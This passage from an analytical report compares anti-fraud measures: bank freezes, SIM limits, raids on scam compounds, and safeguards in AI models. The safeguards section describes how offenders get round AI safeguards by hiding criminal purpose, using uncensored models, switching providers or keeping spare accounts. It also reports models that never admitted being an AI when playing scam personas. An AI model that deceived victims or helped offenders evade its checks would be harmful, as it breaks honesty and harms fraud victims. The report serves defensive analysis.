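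Losses in Singapore show a similar pattern. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lose S$2.9mil in less than three weeks* (2026) reports at least 18 cases in February 2026 in which victims of fake officials handed over valuables such as gold bars, jewellery and luxury watches. They lost an average of about S$161,000, compared with about S$67,000 for all fake-official scams in the first half of the year.

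With losses this large, sending an officer to a suspected handover is probably worthwhile even if many tips are wrong. But the police need to hear about the handover in time, which usually depends on the victim, a relative, a bank teller or a gold dealer becoming suspicious.

### Did tighter bank checks push victims towards gold?

The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that, according to the Singapore police, scammers seem to be shifting to gold to avoid stricter bank checks and better detection of mule accounts. The police recorded at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars. This is a plausible case of displacement, but the order of events makes it hard to confirm.

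Handovers were already increasing before some of the main bank measures began. In August 2025 the police described a "rising trend" of victims withdrawing cash, buying gold or declaring their jewellery and watches before meeting a mule. Some victims first moved money onto their own credit cards, apparently to raise their spending limits and buy more gold. *At least US$5.3 million lost to government official impersonation scams in Singapore* (Cheng, 2025) reports at least 80 cases of in-person collection in June 2025 alone. The extra checks on payments that drain large accounts and the restrictions on mules came in October. They may have prolonged the trend, but only earlier measures could have started it.

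Offenders seem to use several routes at once and vary the mix. Later reports do not show a steady move from banks to gold either. In its review of 2025, the Singapore Police Force said it had seen handovers "previously". It had since seen scammers tell victims to send money to payment apps, or to open a cryptocurrency account, fund it from their bank and transfer the coins. By mid-2026 it was again describing handovers as a continuing trend.

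The monthly counts can't show whether the banks' tighter checks displaced fraud into handovers, because they may not cover the same cases. The count for June 2025, at least 80 cases, includes cash, while the count for the first three weeks of February 2026, at least 18, is described in terms of valuables. If the two were comparable, they would suggest that handovers fell sharply after the banks tightened their checks, which is the opposite of displacement.

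Offenders did not make up all the income they lost. Reported losses to fake officials, including handovers, fell from S$132.9 million in the first half of 2025 to S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026. A proper test of displacement would need monthly case counts for each payment route, starting well before the bank measures.

The routes also need different defences. When a victim deposits cash at a machine, the payment avoids the checks on online transfers, but the scammer still needs a mule account to receive it. When a victim hands over a bank card and PIN, the scammer doesn't need a receiving account, but the courier has to visit a cash machine, where there are cameras and withdrawal limits.

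### Phone lines

Scammers abroad want local phone numbers because people are more likely to answer them. Local numbers also get past blocks on overseas calls, which more than 1.3 million subscribers in Singapore have turned on. Scammers get these numbers by paying people to register SIM cards or by registering the cards through shell companies.

Since 28 February 2026, each person in Singapore can hold no more than ten postpaid SIM cards across all telephone companies. A scam group that wants 1,000 postpaid lines in individuals' names now needs at least 100 people, whereas before it might have managed with fewer. The limit is generous so that it doesn't inconvenience legitimate users.

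Police disrupted more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026, 19% fewer than a year earlier. They link the fall to scammers moving from phone lines to online platforms, since they disrupted more WhatsApp lines, online accounts and websites over the same period. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49.1%. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the annual totals gives a second half to compare with, and makes the picture less simple:

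| Singapore | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams that began with a phone call | 3,206 | 2,271 | 1,631 |
| Mobile lines disrupted | 58,700 | 57,100 | 47,500 |
| WhatsApp lines disrupted | 33,300 | 54,400 | 37,500 |

Phone-call scams fell by 29% in the second half of 2025 and by another 28% in the first half of 2026. The SIM limit applied only in the last four months of that period, and the decline did not speed up. WhatsApp disruptions were higher than a year earlier but 31% lower than in the previous six months, so they do not show a steady move to WhatsApp. The number of disruptions also depends on how hard the police and Meta were looking.

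The fall in phone-call scams may have other causes. Fake-friend cases, in which the offender pretends to be an old friend, dropped from 1,052 in the first half of 2025 to 353 in the first half of 2026. If all of these cases began with a phone call, this drop accounts for about 44% of the fall. Police and their foreign partners broke up a fake-friend syndicate in 2025, which may have contributed more to the fall than any rule about SIM cards. Offenders do not seem to have simply replaced calls with messages, because scams that began on messaging platforms also fell slightly.

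A few companies supplied a large share of the disrupted lines. In 2025 SIMBA supplied over 39,300 of the 105,000 scam-related lines, or 37%. In the first half of 2026 its share was 24%, and eight Telecom, a StarHub brand, supplied 23%. Scammers may have moved to another provider after SIMBA tightened its controls, though the figures alone cannot confirm this. Because the lines are concentrated, the police can inspect a few shops and companies in addition to thousands of individual subscribers. An operation against SIM card abuse in early 2026 led to the arrest of 86 subscribers and 15 retailers.

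### SIM farms

A SIM farm is a rack of SIM cards that sends calls or messages in bulk. A related device, the gateway, connects internet calls to local SIM cards, so a call from abroad arrives as a local one. Both are physical chokepoints of a kind because they need power, a supply of cards and a location within reach of a local network. Police in Singapore, Hong Kong and Malaysia disrupted a syndicate that ran gateways for scam calls between April and June 2025.

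In October 2025, police in Latvia, working with Austria, Estonia and Europol, shut down a service that rented out phone numbers to criminals. They arrested seven people and seized about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. Europol linked the service to more than 3,200 frauds in Austria and Latvia. Many websites send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and Europol estimated that customers had used the service's numbers to create over 49 million online accounts. Seizing a SIM farm can therefore make it harder for scammers to use messaging apps as well as telephones.

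The British government proposed in 2025 to ban possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. A ban would let police act when they find the equipment, without proving that its owner took part in a particular fraud. Its effect would depend on how easily offenders could host the devices in another country or get numbers over the internet. To measure that effect, police would need to track how many scam messages reach people in the weeks after a seizure and whether the price of renting a number rises, rather than just count seized cards.

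### Scam compounds

Many people who send scam messages work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups there that use trafficking victims as forced labour. Investment fraud is their best-documented business, but a compound with callers, phones and internet access can also run impersonation fraud.

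Governments tried several ways of closing scam compounds in 2025. In February, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet to towns across its border with Myanmar, and local militias then released about 7,000 people from compounds. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds on that border, and more than 1,500 people fled into Thailand. That month, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with running forced-labour scam compounds and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

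A raid removes workers and equipment from a site, while sanctions and seizures target the owners' money. The owners can rebuild after a raid if they still have funds, protection from local officials and a way to recruit workers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in April 2025 that groups under pressure were moving to more remote parts of Southeast Asia and expanding into Africa, South Asia and the Pacific. Goh cites the office's estimate that scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. The increase suggests that closing compounds had not yet reduced total losses, though losses might have grown faster without the raids.

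AI could make compounds easier to move. If one worker with good software can handle as many victims as several could before, a group needs fewer beds and guards and may fit into a few rented houses. That might reduce the demand for trafficked labour, but police would have fewer large sites to find.

International operations more often reach people at the other end of the fraud. FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam units, grew from six jurisdictions in October 2024 to 15 by September 2026. Its two operations in 2025 led to interviews with more than 35,600 mules and the arrest of 2,100 people. Separately, Singapore and foreign police dismantled 17 syndicates in 2025, including call centres whose staff posed as officials. They arrested at least 47 suspects overseas and arrested or traced 194 people in Singapore. Since police arrest local helpers more often than managers abroad, an analyst should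 record each person's role before using the number of arrests to measure damage to a syndicate.

Some of the people police find in compounds are victims of a serious crime. Thousands of the workers released in early 2025 waited for weeks in makeshift camps on the Myanmar side of the border before they could go home. Others risk being prosecuted for frauds they committed under threat, or being moved to another compound if the owners hear of a raid in advance.

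It can be difficult to tell which workers in a scam compound are there by force. The Star's *Singapore offered help to nine citizens who might have been baited* (2025) reports that Singapore offered consular help to nine citizens whom syndicates were thought to have manipulated into working abroad. Only three accepted, and the government did not have enough evidence to conclude that any of the nine had been captives. Police therefore need to arrange interpreters, shelter and a way to screen workers for trafficking before a raid. A raid that frees captives may be worth carrying out even if the fraud resumes elsewhere, so evaluators should assess its effects on the workers and on the fraud separately.

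## Safeguards in AI models and voice-cloning services

Gressel and colleagues found that many scam workers use ChatGPT every day. An AI company may therefore be able to interfere with a fraud while the offenders are still drafting the first message, before any bank or police force has a reason to investigate.

### Where each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | What it does | Step of the script | What it depends on |
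|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines a request that it recognises as harmful | Preparation, contact, persuasion | The request reveals its purpose |
| Classifier | Separate software screens requests and replies, and blocks some of them | Preparation, contact, persuasion | Fraudulent text differs from ordinary text |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider looks for patterns across conversations and closes accounts | Any step where offenders use the model, often after the fraud has begun | The offender cannot easily open another account |
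| Customer identity check | The provider finds out who is buying the service | Preparation | The documents are genuine and belong to the customer |
| Consent check | A voice-cloning service confirms that the speaker agreed to the copy | Preparation | The offender has no other tool without a check |
| Watermark | The tool marks synthetic audio or images so that software can recognise them | Persuasion, or the investigation afterwards | Somebody has the right detector and uses it |

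During training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests, so this safeguard is part of the model. A classifier is a separate program that a company can update without retraining the model. Companies usually combine several safeguards. Google, for example, says it uses classifiers, builds protections into its Gemini models and disables malicious accounts.

None of these measures deals with the receiving account, the courier or the cash-out. That could change if AI agents start sending payments, because the company running an agent could then check where the money is going.

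### Testing a fraud from planning to scaling up

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, tests AI assistance to offenders in nine scenarios that cover romance scams, CEO scams and identity theft. The offender in each is a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person, or an organised group. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios and questions were realistic.

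Each conversation has twelve fixed questions, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the target, creating a false identity, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. The researchers wrote two versions of each question, one that states the criminal purpose and one that gives an innocent-sounding reason, which makes 9 × 12 × 2 = 216 questions. They put these to 14 models in various configurations, for 20,088 evaluations in total.

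Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 1 to 6 for how usable it was. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for immediate use 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves. GPT-4.1's scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the experts agreed more closely with one another (0.85).

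The reply scored 1 or 2 in 88.5% of cases and 4 or more in 5.6%. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning altered to remove their safeguards, and their replies scored 4 or more in 22.5% of cases. The study's totals imply 31 model configurations, so the rate for the other 29 was about 4.4%. The uncensored models therefore gave ready-to-use material about five times as often as the others.

These rates are per reply, and an offender may need only one useful reply. If each reply had an independent 4.4% chance of being ready to use, about 42% of the twelve-question conversations would contain at least one such reply. The real share is probably lower, because these replies are likely to cluster in certain models and scenarios.

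Models gave more help when the criminal purpose was concealed, by an average of 0.86 points on the six-point scale. The offender's technical skill made little difference. CEO fraud received the most help of the three crimes. Even with the criminal purpose stated, its average score was 1.62, compared with 1.17 for identity theft. Both scores are low, and CEO fraud probably scored higher because it involves writing like an executive, which is normal office work. The identity theft questions were more technical, and models almost always refused them when the purpose was explicit.

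The researchers conclude that text models give relatively little help with these crimes unless the offender makes an extensive effort to get around the safeguards. That conclusion is reasonable given their results, and it is consistent with the daily use of ChatGPT in scam compounds. The test measures whether models supply criminal know-how and materials, but compound workers already have a playbook and mostly want a message translated or a reply polished. Such requests contain little that would trigger a refusal.

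The study has other limits. It covers only text, so it does not measure how easily an offender could clone a voice. It tested only simple ways round the safeguards, and relied on experts' judgement of what an ordinary web search would have found. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The script also has no separate stage for receiving or laundering the money, so an offender who got excellent answers to all twelve questions might still have no account for the victim to pay into.

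### Why friendly messages pass the filters

Gressel and colleagues tested three screening tools that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 conversations in each of four categories. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three experts reviewed 40% of these for realism. The researchers ran the tools on every message and counted a conversation as flagged if any message triggered an alert.

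| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers found that every alert on the romance-baiting conversations was a mistake, so the 18.8% does not represent partial success. In one conversation, the tool classed a joke about liking someone's awkwardness as harassment. A moderator could not tell from an alert like that that the conversation was a scam. The rate may be higher than in ordinary chats only because the conversations were longer, since a filter has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a week of messages.

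OpenAI's tool and Perspective screen mainly for abusive or harmful speech, which explains why they missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard has categories that cover crime, and the tax scams were short, urgent and threatening. That is encouraging for detecting official impersonation, where callers often threaten arrest. But the test compared the scams with ordinary chats. Real tax offices also send demands with deadlines and penalties, and a filter that blocked those would be hard to use.

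The romance-baiting messages contained very little that the filters could detect. A scammer who asks how someone's day went writes the same words as a friend would. Executive impersonation poses a similar problem, because real companies make confidential acquisitions and real suppliers change banks. The message is fraudulent because the sender is lying about who they are, and the text alone may not reveal that.

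Gressel and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This should work better than judging one message at a time, but a provider may have only part of the conversation. If a senior scammer takes over to ask for money and writes without AI, the provider never processes the most incriminating message.

As another safeguard, models are expected to admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. The researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the human-sounding partner from their week-long experiment, then asked each one five such questions, 20 times each. The models never admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. All three were from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better, but victims should not rely on asking.

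### The fraud networks that AI companies found

Unlike a filter that checks single messages, a provider can examine an account's activity over weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two fraud networks that the company banned, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a third. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes one case in its section on scams.

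| Network | What the model did | What people and other systems did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency for Indonesian men (OpenAI, February) | Wrote adverts and messages, ran a chatbot "receptionist", translated for staff | Human "mentors" pressed victims to pay by bank transfer or digital wallet | Hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, judging by the scammers' own messages |
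| Fake law firms offering to recover stolen money (OpenAI, February) | Translated messages, imitated a lawyer's style, made false credentials | Scammers used websites and messaging apps, and victims paid in cryptocurrency | Thousands of dollars from individual victims, from the same kind of evidence |
| Investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams (OpenAI, July) | Created personas and forged documents, translated messages, kept staff records | Workers, some of them possibly trafficked, dealt with victims | Hundreds of targets, total losses unknown |
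| More than 20 deceptive dating apps (Anthropic, September) | Ran over 4,700 personas | Paid workers made video calls, and other companies' models handled images and suggested replies | At least 25,000 people in two weeks, no loss figure |

The two networks that impersonated lawyers and police most resemble the frauds in the earlier scripts. The false law firms approached people who had already lost money to a scam, using some material made to look as if it came from IC3 itself. They also produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help, much like the nondisclosure agreement in the New York bank case. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms have publicly warned about the scam.

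OpenAI could not verify the figures for victims and money, which come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. A worker might exaggerate to impress a manager, and OpenAI has no bank records to check them against.

In the dating-app case, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 94 for each of the 25,000 people. The operator's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed that the company advertised its service as fully human. The model stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The account as a whole would have looked much less ordinary, because it had thousands of personas under one operator. He and Loh found something similar on the payment side, where a weak warning sign became reliable once they looked at which receiving accounts the suspicious users had in common.

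The operator still needed real people to convince users that the app was authentic, and a way to take payments. Users paid for messages with in-app coins, so app stores and payment processors also had a chance to act. Anthropic passed details of the apps to Apple and Google.

Google's 2026 publications give less detail on fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) focuses on hacking and influence operations and describes no fraud network. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes police impersonators who register Google accounts in bulk under official-sounding names, then demand "legal fees" over voice or video calls. Google says it suspends such accounts but does not say how many it found or whether the impersonators used Gemini.

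The number of published cases cannot show whether fraudsters are using AI more or less. Anthropic (2025) listed four fraud case studies in its August 2025 report, compared with one in September 2026. The company chooses the most notable and novel cases, so the drop may only mean that ordinary scams were no longer novel.

### Checks on cloned voices

A consent check can stop an offender from copying a particular person's voice. The service might ask the speaker to read a given sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the sample the customer wants to clone. Someone who had only a social media video of the Dover woman's daughter would not have had that recording.

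A service that only asks customers to declare that they have the right to use a voice offers much less protection, because a fraudster can lie. The declaration may still make an honest customer stop and think. An analyst can test a service by getting a volunteer's permission to use a public recording of their voice, then seeing whether the service will clone it without proof of that permission.

An identity check on the customer gives police a name to follow up if somebody reports the clone, though it does not establish whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. But offenders can use other people's documents, as the Hong Kong groups did when they opened bank accounts with altered identity cards. A voice service is unlikely to check documents more carefully than a bank.

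Watermarking is a later safeguard, in which the voice tool makes slight changes throughout the audio that a listener cannot hear but the right software can detect. A watermark could have helped the mother in Dover only if it had survived the compression of the phone line and her phone or telephone company had been checking the call for it.

A watermark may be more useful to investigators. If the voicemail in Osceola County contained one, the case would move from grade B to grade A, and investigators might be able to use it to identify the company that produced the voice. That company might have the customer's payment details and a log of what else the customer generated. Finding no watermark would prove little, because the voice could have come from a human mimic or a tool that adds no mark.

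### The case for acting at the model

A safeguard that works before the first call spares the victim distress as well as financial loss. By the time a bank teller stops a withdrawal, the customer may have spent an hour believing that her daughter is in jail. Consent checks are also little burden to honest users, since few people have a good reason to copy a stranger's voice without asking.

Banning a network's accounts can disrupt several kinds of fraud. The Cambodian network that OpenAI reported in July ran four types of scam, and losing its accounts would have affected all of them, however the victims paid. A payment control may cover only one country or payment route. AI companies serve offenders and victims in many countries, so their safeguards can protect people whose banks and police do little about fraud.

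Safeguards may also deter people who would try a fraud if it were easy but would give up after a refusal. This is plausible, especially for a lone offender with poor English and no technical skills. None of the tests or threat reports measures this deterrent effect, though, because people who give up leave almost no trace.

The evidence that providers can produce leads is better. The July investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, and OpenAI passed information to other companies and the authorities. Providers may also have records that a bank lacks. The fake dating agency used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and how much the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. Police who received such a list in time could warn people who were still paying. The FBI's warnings to cryptocurrency investors suggest that such warnings could save victims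 a lot of money. OpenAI's account of the case does not mention warnings to the victims.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. A filter that blocked every message resembling a scam would also block potential victims who paste in a suspicious text to ask whether it is genuine.

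### What offenders can use instead

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but other people can remove that training, and nobody can monitor the conversations or ban the user. Downloaded copies also keep working after the developer withdraws the model.

Fraudsters do not seem to need a very capable model. In the AI Security Institute's test, the highest score for usable material went to an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger or newer models showed no clear tendency to give more help.

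Restricting offenders to weaker AI models does less to hinder fraud than some other kinds of misuse. Anthropic also describes a researcher planning experiments on bird flu, whose work its classifiers confined to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that those models gave much less help than its best ones would have. This restriction is useful when the task is difficult, but it achieves much less when the task is to write a convincing email about an unpaid invoice.

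Offenders can also go to another company. The dating-app operator already used several providers' models for different jobs. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator of a platform for researchers regained access within days of a ban, and later sent other models requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The biology platform and the influence campaign were not frauds, and the people behind them may have had more money and skill than a typical scam group.

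Some groups prepare for bans by keeping spare accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a market for tools that register and pool accounts with AI companies, though its examples come from hacking groups.

A fraud group can also fall back on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network that wanted fewer errors and more efficiency. After a ban, a group like that could return to human translators and its old scripts, but it would probably work more slowly and make more mistakes. A ban could be more disruptive for an operation built around AI, such as the dating apps, which would have needed an enormous staff to send the same number of messages.

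A safeguard's effect therefore depends on how quickly offenders find a substitute and how much worse that substitute is. Researchers measured this for PayPal accounts in the study of services that attacked websites for a fee. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for fraud groups that lose their AI accounts.

### What a ban count measures

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and does not show how many of the accounts belonged to fraudsters.

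Even a count restricted to fraud would be hard to interpret. The dating-app operator had many throwaway accounts, so banning one group could add one or several hundred to the total. If the group opened new accounts as fast as it lost old ones, the count would rise while the fraud continued.

The group in the earlier example contacts 100,000 people a week and persuades 100 of them to pay, but has enough mule accounts for only 80 payments. If a ban stops it from contacting anyone for two days, it persuades about 71 people that week, so the ban prevents nine of the 80 frauds the group would have completed. If the group had mule accounts for only 60 payments, the same ban would prevent none, because the group would still persuade more people than it could collect from.

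To estimate how many frauds a provider's bans prevented, an analyst would need to know how many groups it banned, how long each took to return, and how many people they were in contact with when banned. Providers could easily publish the number of groups banned, and could estimate return times from accounts they later link to the same group. They have partial records of the people contacted, such as the fake dating agency's daily reports. Banks and police would have to find out whether those people went on to pay somebody, and would need the providers' leads to do so.

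## Comparing what the two kinds of measure prevent

Nobody can rank an AI company that banned 1,000 accounts against a bank that froze $1 million, because neither number is an amount of loss prevented. A fair comparison has to meet four conditions:

- Both estimates cover the same frauds. A consent check for voice cloning looks best in frauds that imitate relatives, and a freeze looks best in large bank transfers.
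- Both cover the same period and date each fraud in the same way, such as by when the victim paid.
- Both count the net reduction in losses, after offenders have switched to other methods or victims.
- Both include the costs to honest users, such as delayed payments and wrongly closed accounts.

### What the published totals leave out

Frozen sums may include money that banks would have stopped anyway. Ban counts do not measure money, and averted sums depend on a guess about what people would otherwise have lost.

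Averted sums can overstate how much fraud a measure prevented. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that the Australian bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after seeing a scam warning. Some of these customers probably avoided a fraud, but others may have given up on a legitimate purchase or paid the same scammer later from another bank.

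The amount of losses averted also depends on how many warnings go out. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) puts averted losses for that year at S$348 million or more, with over 32,800 text alerts sent. Averted losses in the first half of 2026 were S$127.1 million, 27% below the average half-year of 2025, and the number of alerts fell by 29%. The total may have fallen simply because police and banks had fewer victims to warn.

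Complaint counts can rise even when fraud losses fall. GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* describes a trial in which people practised recognising fraud in a telephone game. Six to nine months later, they had lost 20% less money to fraud than people without the training but had filed 67% more fraud complaints with the regulator. An analyst who saw only the complaint counts might have concluded that the training made things worse.

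Companies can also improve a published number more than they reduce the harm. A Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents (Carrier Management, 2025) found that staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, identified the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts in its public advert library. Staff then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scam adverts they found, and the searches soon turned up almost nothing. Meta replies that the deleted adverts disappeared from its platforms too. That is a real benefit, but the searches no longer measured how many scam adverts remained under other terms.

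### A bounding calculation

Without good data on what AI safeguards prevent, an analyst can at least work out what would have to be true for them to match a payment control. The share of losses that a safeguard prevents is

share prevented = *s* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

where *s* is the share of losses that depended on AI, *b* is the share of that AI use the safeguard blocks, and *r* is the share of blocked offenders who find a substitute.

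The FBI's AI tag gives *s* = 4.3%. Suppose a safeguard blocks half of that use (*b* = 0.5) and 60% of the blocked offenders find another tool or manage without one (*r* = 0.6). The safeguard then prevents 0.043 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9% of losses, or about $180 million of the $20.9 billion reported. At the FBI's request, banks froze money equal to 3.3% of losses. With the same *b* and *r*, safeguards would match the freezes only if about 16% of losses depended on AI.

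Only *s* comes from data. Nobody has measured *b* or *r* for fraud, so their values above are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the share of losses that would have to depend on AI for safeguards to prevent as much as the freezes.

| Share of AI use blocked (*b*) | 30% find a substitute | 60% find a substitute | 90% find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 33% | Impossible (over 100%) |
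| 50% | 9% | 16% | 65% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 41% |

Every figure in the table is above 4.3%, so safeguards prevent less than the freezes in all nine cases if the AI tag is right. But if only a quarter of the AI-dependent losses carry the tag, the true share is about 17%, and safeguards prevent more than the freezes in four of the nine. The amount safeguards would prevent ranges from $5 million (*s* = 1%, *b* = 0.25, *r* = 0.9) to about $2 billion (*s* = 17%, *b* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3).

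The tag also differs slightly from *s* because it includes frauds that might have succeeded without AI. If half the tagged losses would have happened anyway, *s* falls to about 2% and the $180 million falls to $90 million.

### Treating the freezes the same way

So far the comparison favours the freezes, because the $679 million is a gross figure and the $180 million is net of substitution.

Banks would have recovered some of the frozen money without the FBI, perhaps including the home buyers' $449,000 that the team found on hold. The best available benchmark comes from Britain, where the victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of refundable claims. If American banks alone would have recovered 16% of the $1.164 billion in these incidents, the FBI's process added about $493 million, or 2.4% of losses. Safeguards would then match that at *s* = 12%. But the British figure covers instant payments,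 and banks may recover a larger share of large wires when a company notices them quickly.

Offenders can also replace a frozen payment by defrauding someone else. If they replace 60% of what they lose to freezes, the same rate as for blocked AI use, the $493 million falls to $197 million, only slightly more than the $180 million for safeguards.

This near-tie is no more reliable than the original gap of almost four to one. Replacing a frozen payment is probably harder than replacing an AI account, because the group must persuade another victim and perhaps find another mule. If offenders replaced only 20% of frozen payments, the freezes would still prevent $394 million in losses. The comparison therefore depends heavily on two substitution rates that nobody has measured.

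The freezes also reach only a small share of losses. The incidents in which the FBI's team intervened accounted for 5.6% of reported losses, not much more than the 4.3% with an AI tag. The freezes prevent more loss mainly because they catch 58% of the money in those incidents, while the assumed safeguard has a net effect on only 20% of the tagged losses.

The two figures also have different baselines. The FBI's 2025 losses come from frauds that succeeded despite the safeguards AI companies already had, so the formula estimates what a further safeguard would add. The freeze figure records what an existing process achieved. For someone deciding what to fund next, a better comparison is between a further safeguard and an improvement in freezing. Raising the success rate from 58% to 68% in the same incidents would freeze another $116 million, less than the $180 million. Doubling the number of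 incidents in which a freeze is attempted could freeze up to $679 million more, but the additional incidents would probably be smaller or reach the FBI later.

### The answer changes with the victim

For people aged 60 and over, the result is reversed, and safeguards would prevent more than freezes. This group's AI-tagged losses were $352 million, or 4.5% of their total losses. With *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, safeguards would prevent about $70 million, more than twice the $32.9 million that banks froze for this age group. A large part of the tagged money is probably investment fraud, where false tags may be common, so the true figure could be much lower. But banks freeze so little of what older victims lose that even a weak safeguard might prevent as much or more.

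By contrast, only 1.0% of losses from business email compromise have an AI tag, so the same safeguard would prevent about $6 million of them. The FBI does not publish the amount frozen for this type of fraud alone, but this fraud used to account for most of the incidents, so the amount is probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Neither kind of measure could prevent more than that among reported cases, even a perfect consent check on every voice-cloning service. Such a check might still be worthwhile, because it would be little trouble for honest users.

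Call-backs, bank warnings and questions from tellers also stop payments, and those cases never reach the FBI's freezing team, so a comparison that counts only freezes understates what payment controls can prevent.

### Rules for online platforms

Social media companies can also stop a fraud before it reaches the victim, without controlling the AI model or the money. One way is advertiser verification, in which the platform checks an advertiser's identity before running its adverts. Taiwan and Singapore require it.

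According to Carrier Management, Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately cut scam adverts in those two places by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports falls of 96% for investment scam adverts and 94% for identity impersonation. The ministry's figures are compatible with Meta's because they cover a longer period and a set of measures that includes large fines, a public reporting portal and a government system that scans Meta's adverts.

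The same documents contain unusually direct evidence of displacement. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the adverts more often to users in other countries, without the offenders having to do anything. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. In an account published in the Taipei Times (2025), a reporter describes buying mock scam adverts on Meta. He could not aim them at Taiwan or Singapore, but he could choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil.

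The worldwide gain from verification in Taiwan is the fall there minus the rise elsewhere, a figure the documents do not include. A national evaluation would have counted the whole fall as a success.

Platforms can reach a far larger share of fraud than the AI tag suggests model safeguards can. Horwitz and Tham (2025) report an estimate by Meta's safety staff that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. If those scams also account for a third of losses, and verification stops 29% of them, the formula gives 9.7% of losses prevented before substitution. Verification would then match the FBI's gross freezes even if two-thirds of blocked offenders found another way in. The 9.7% is an upper estimate because many of those scams begin with a private message or a marketplace listing instead of an advert.

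Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue. Some of that revenue comes from scam adverts, and losing it would not harm honest users. Honest advertisers would face delays and paperwork, and would pay whatever share of the checking fee Meta passed on to them. One vendor quoted a fee of at least $20 per advertiser.

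### What caused the fall in Singapore?

Singapore has used almost every measure in this comparison except safeguards in AI models, and its losses in the first half of 2026 were 17.9% lower than a year earlier. Losses to fake officials fell by 31.7%, while losses to business email compromise rose by 193.1%. Excluding business email compromise, losses fell by about 26%.

The Singapore Police Force says "multiple factors" contributed. Comparing the measures with the half-yearly figures rules out some simple explanations. The second-half figures below are the annual totals minus the first-half figures.

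| Half-year | Reported scams | Losses | Measures that began |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 26,563 | S$522m | First codes of practice for online platforms (June) |
| Second half of 2024 | 24,938 | Roughly S$600m | |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | S$500m | Cryptocurrency tracing team (March) |
| Second half of 2025 | 17,664 | S$413m | Orders restricting victims' accounts (July), mule restrictions and bank holds (October), caning (30 December) |
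| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | S$411m | SIM card limit (February), cryptocurrency restrictions on mules (April), end of PayNow nicknames (June) |

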